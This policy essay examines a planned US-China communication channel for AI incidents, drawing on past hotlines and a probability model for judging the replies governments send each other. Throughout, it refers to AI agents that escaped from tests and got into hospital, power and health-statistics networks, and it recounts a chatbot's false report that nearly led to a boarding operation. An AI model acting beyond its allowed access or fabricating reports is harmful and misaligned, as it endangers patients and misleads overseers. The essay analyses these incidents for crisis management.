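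## Direct lines between rival governments

Even investigators that Washington and Beijing both trusted would need weeks to report, but a government whose hospitals are offline has to decide within hours whether it is under attack. In the meantime, it can ask the suspected government directly through an incident channel, a line that governments agree on in advance for warning or questioning each other about an incident.

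After the intrusions at hospitals and power companies, the government that found them could use a direct line to warn that the same agents may be in the other country's networks. The suspected government could deny that it ordered anything, or admit that one of its companies had lost track of a test. Either could ask for data, such as who rented a server. They could announce containment steps beforehand, so that suddenly cutting network links does not look like preparation for war. Such contact would matter most after a loss of control, the scenario in which players in RAND's exercise wanted to work closely with China.

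A direct line cannot make a denial believable, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. The other government also doesn't have to answer, and the official who answers may know no more about the incident than Washington knew about the Hugging Face agents on 17 July 2026.

### The line between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that,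 a day later, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

Beijing accepted within the week. On 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House published its list of results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In the American version, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese version has nearly the same sentence, with "AI" in place of "SI". Both texts also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due "by November 2026" in the American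 version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

Neither text devotes more than one sentence to the channel. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Officials may one day have to decide which of the two lines to use for an incident involving AI agents in a power grid.

Bessent gave a slightly fuller account in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

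Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. His remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) do not mention the incident channel.

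It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had expected the Shenzhen summit to advance it, but a caption on a column by Gilad Abiri, published in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, still gave November as the date of the next round. Trump and Xi should meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

| Question | What is public | What is missing |
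|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | In September, incidents that could threaten national security; in November, "serious incidents" | A definition, and who applies it |
| Who operates the line? | Bessent and He Lifeng led the talks | The offices that will staff it, and their hours |
| How fast must each side act? | Bessent wants prompt warnings | Any deadline for a warning or a reply |
| What follows an alert? | Nothing | Whether the other side must answer, share data or preserve logs |
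| Do companies take part? | No role announced | How a developer's information would reach the line |
| Do other countries take part? | Both texts describe a line between two states | Whether either side may pass an alert on |

The channel's scope may be its biggest weakness in an incident of unknown origin. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) says it covers serious incidents involving each country's own models. A government can send such a warning only once it knows that the model comes from its own country. That would have suited the US government on 21 July, but a victim in Hugging Face's position on 16 July would have wanted to ask, "Is this yours?" Nobody has said whether governments will be able to use the line to ask questions. It is also unclear who should send the alert if criminals in a third country are running a Chinese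 open-weight model.

China seems to want firmer terms. People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, that there had been too little time in September to settle details. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* argues that the two sides should define what counts as a major risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, presents the main dispute as who decides that a threat is serious, and raises the concern that Washington will decide alone.

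The same commentary retells a CNN report about a near miss earlier in 2026. An American military analyst had used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation before a senior analyst noticed that the report was baseless. A call to Beijing might have exposed the error sooner. But if the report had been true, the call would have warned the ship, so officers would have had reason to hesitate. Under the published scope, the United States probably would not have had to tell China about the episode afterwards either.

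### Who answers for each government

The two governments had held talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. China's foreign ministry led its side, and the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

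The new talks run through different offices. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Bessent and He have Trump's and Xi's attention, which probably helped them agree so quickly. However, a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two presidents extended their trade truce by only two months at the September summit. China has previously suspended contacts in protest, cancelling several military and climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

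Trade officials also wouldn't know whether a laboratory's agents have escaped. The line would work better if each side connected it to a technical office that can reach the country's developers at night, and involved ministers only for decisions.

### The accusations of copying

On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent made his proposal, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The companies allegedly used distillation, training their own models on the outputs of the American ones. The agencies said the campaigns probably had "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless.

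The talks went ahead anyway, so a public accusation doesn't have to close a channel. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the two sides can have an alert system without first trusting each other, as long as they recognise that they share vulnerabilities. Both governments have also kept the talks separate from their disputes over AI models and chips. The US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent still spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models after it.

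The accusations may do more damage when one side asks for evidence. Suppose American AI agents get into the computer systems of Chinese hospitals and Beijing wants the transcripts. Those transcripts are outputs of an advanced American model, perhaps with its full reasoning, which is the kind of material the United States accuses Chinese companies of collecting for distillation. American officials would have an honest reason to refuse, but Beijing might not believe it. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand to share a minimum set of data, such as network addresses, times and stolen passwords, which would help a victim but be nearly useless for training a model.

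### How earlier hotlines performed

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could take half a day to reach President John F. Kennedy in readable form. The two governments opened a direct line the following year. It was a teletype link rather than a telephone, and operators tested it every hour.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first put to serious use during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the two governments exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast, and killed 34 of its crew. Washington did not know at first who the attackers were. After Israel admitted that its forces had hit the ship, which it called a mistake, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that American aircraft were flying there only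 to investigate. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, passed this on to Egypt, and the aircraft caused no further alarm. The Soviet navy could watch the aircraft for itself, which made Johnson's message easier to believe.

The line was much less useful when one side had something to hide. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed that government's leader. Carter said publicly that the answer was false, and relations deteriorated sharply.

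In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on direct links for cyber incidents, partly using their existing connection for messages about nuclear weapons. American officials first used that connection for a cyber matter on 31 October 2016, when they warned Russia about interfering in the US presidential election, three weeks after publicly accusing it of doing so. By American accounts, Russia's reply was noncommittal, and WikiLeaks kept publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen. Officials saw no attempt to alter votes on election day, but nobody can show that the warning prevented one. In December the United States expelled 35 Russian diplomats.

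Crisis communication between the United States and China has a worse record. Lim and Kok recall that when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The United States blamed an outdated map, apologised, paid compensation and dismissed an intelligence officer. China never fully accepted the explanation, so even steps like these may not persuade a government that finds the explanation implausible.

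On 1 April 2001, a US Navy spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan Island. A direct line had linked the two presidents since 1998, but for hours the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. Each government blamed the other's pilot. China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days and released them after the United States sent a letter that used the words "very sorry" without accepting blame for the collision.

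On 4 February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. China insisted it was a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, but China refused, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The two countries' defence ministers did not hold substantive talks again until April 2024.

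In these three cases, one government described at least part of the incident as an accident, and the other was angry or suspicious. Two governments would be in the same position if an AI escaped from a test. The cases are well known because communication failed, so they probably make failure look more common than it is. Still, China seems to treat silence as a form of protest, and its officials may be unable to speak until the leadership has chosen a position. Governments could therefore authorise the operators of an AI line in advance to confirm receipt of messages and exchange agreed technical data without commenting on blame.

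Most countries have no direct line to a rival government. Since May 2024 they have been able to use a UN directory, which lists a diplomatic and a technical contact for cyber incidents in each participating state. About half of the UN's members joined in its first few months, and the UN sends test messages to check that the contacts respond. Participation is voluntary, and nobody has to answer a real request. States have published too little about using the directory to judge whether it has calmed a crisis. But it would give a small country whose hospitals were damaged in an incident someone to write to. UN experts also agreed in 2021 that telling a state about an attack from its territory does not by itself imply that the state is responsible.

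### Which messages would be worth believing

In one hypothetical case, American investigators find AI agents in hospital networks and see the hostname of a Chinese laboratory in the traffic. The US government considers it equally likely that China ordered an attack and that the laboratory lost control of a test, so it calls the Chinese government.

Washington must first decide how much to reveal. Details will help China to hide if it is attacking, but China needs them to find the right test if the laboratory has had an accident. Washington can start with facts that the intruder must already know, such as the hostname and the times the agents connected. This still tells China that Washington has noticed the intrusion, but reveals little about how.

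How much a reply should change Washington's mind depends on how often each kind of government would send it. With the two explanations equally likely at first, the probability of an attack after the reply is

g / (g + i)

where g is how often a government that ordered the attack would send the message, and i is how often one with an accident to deal with would. The table gives illustrative values, with each reply considered separately.

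| Reply from Beijing | i | g | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We did not order this" | 95% | 95% | 0.50 |
| "The laboratory has stopped the agents", and the traffic ends within the hour | 70% | 30% | 0.30 |
| A list of the servers and stolen passwords in use, which matches the victims' logs | 60% | 10% | 0.14 |
| An offer to let a neutral team read the transcripts, followed by access | 30% | 2% | 0.06 |

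The bare denial is worthless as evidence because the sender gives up nothing by making it and Washington can't check it. Washington can check whether the agents have stopped, but an attacker that already has what it wanted might stop them too. The list is more convincing because Washington can check it and an attacker that sent it would lose its access once the hospitals changed those passwords and blocked those servers. An attacker might still give up half of its entry points to protect the rest, so the victims should keep searching for others.

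The significance of silence also depends on how long it lasts. An innocent government would send the list within a week 60% of the time, so its absence after a week would raise the probability of an attack to 0.69. On the first day, however, the laboratory may not know that anything is wrong. If an innocent government could produce the list that quickly only 5% of the time and a guilty one would do so 1% of the time, silence would leave the probability at 0.51. Washington should therefore give almost no weight to an empty answer on day one, and the line needs a deadline after which "we are checking" is no longer an adequate reply.

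Beijing, for its part, may suspect that the United States invented the intrusion to get a look inside a Chinese laboratory. The hostname alone would not resolve that suspicion, but Washington could let a third country's experts examine one hospital's logs. If Washington plans to block traffic from several Chinese networks, it should announce which ones, when and for how long. Like Johnson's message about the aircraft, this would give the other side a statement to compare with what happens next.

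Some Chinese experts share the concern behind such an exchange. A text from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, warns that powers that deeply mistrust each other could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. A direct line won't remove that mistrust, but it would let an innocent government offer more than a denial.

### What the allies would not hear

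The hospitals may also be in France, Brazil and Japan, which are not connected to the line. A channel between Washington and Beijing, for instance, would not have informed Australia about the OpenAI agent that got into its health statistics.

Allies would also have reason to fear a private settlement. To end the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American nuclear missiles from Turkey, without consulting the Turkish government or telling most NATO allies. The secrecy probably made it easier for both leaders to back down, and it may have helped prevent a nuclear war. But the two governments had traded away part of a third country's defences. After an AI accident, the United States and China might similarly agree not to publish the transcripts or to drop a demand for compensation, even if most of the damaged hospitals were in other countries.

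Even an honest exchange could split a coalition. If Beijing sent the list of servers in confidence, Washington's estimate of the probability of an attack would fall to 0.14, while allies who had not seen the list would stay at 0.50. An ally whose threshold for sanctions was 0.33 would still want them, and Washington would refuse but be unable to explain why. The allies might well conclude that Washington had made a deal with Beijing.

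The two governments could agree in advance that either may pass on technical details, such as stolen passwords and server addresses, to every affected country within a few hours. They could keep the rest of the conversation private, as long as neither claimed to settle blame or compensation on behalf of others. An ally would then know that the two had talked and could ask Washington how the exchange had changed the American assessment. Beijing would probably send somewhat less under this rule, since an attacker's accomplice might be among the recipients. Sharing seems worth that drawback for passwords that still open hospital networks, because the hospitals can't change them until somebody tells them which ones the agents have.
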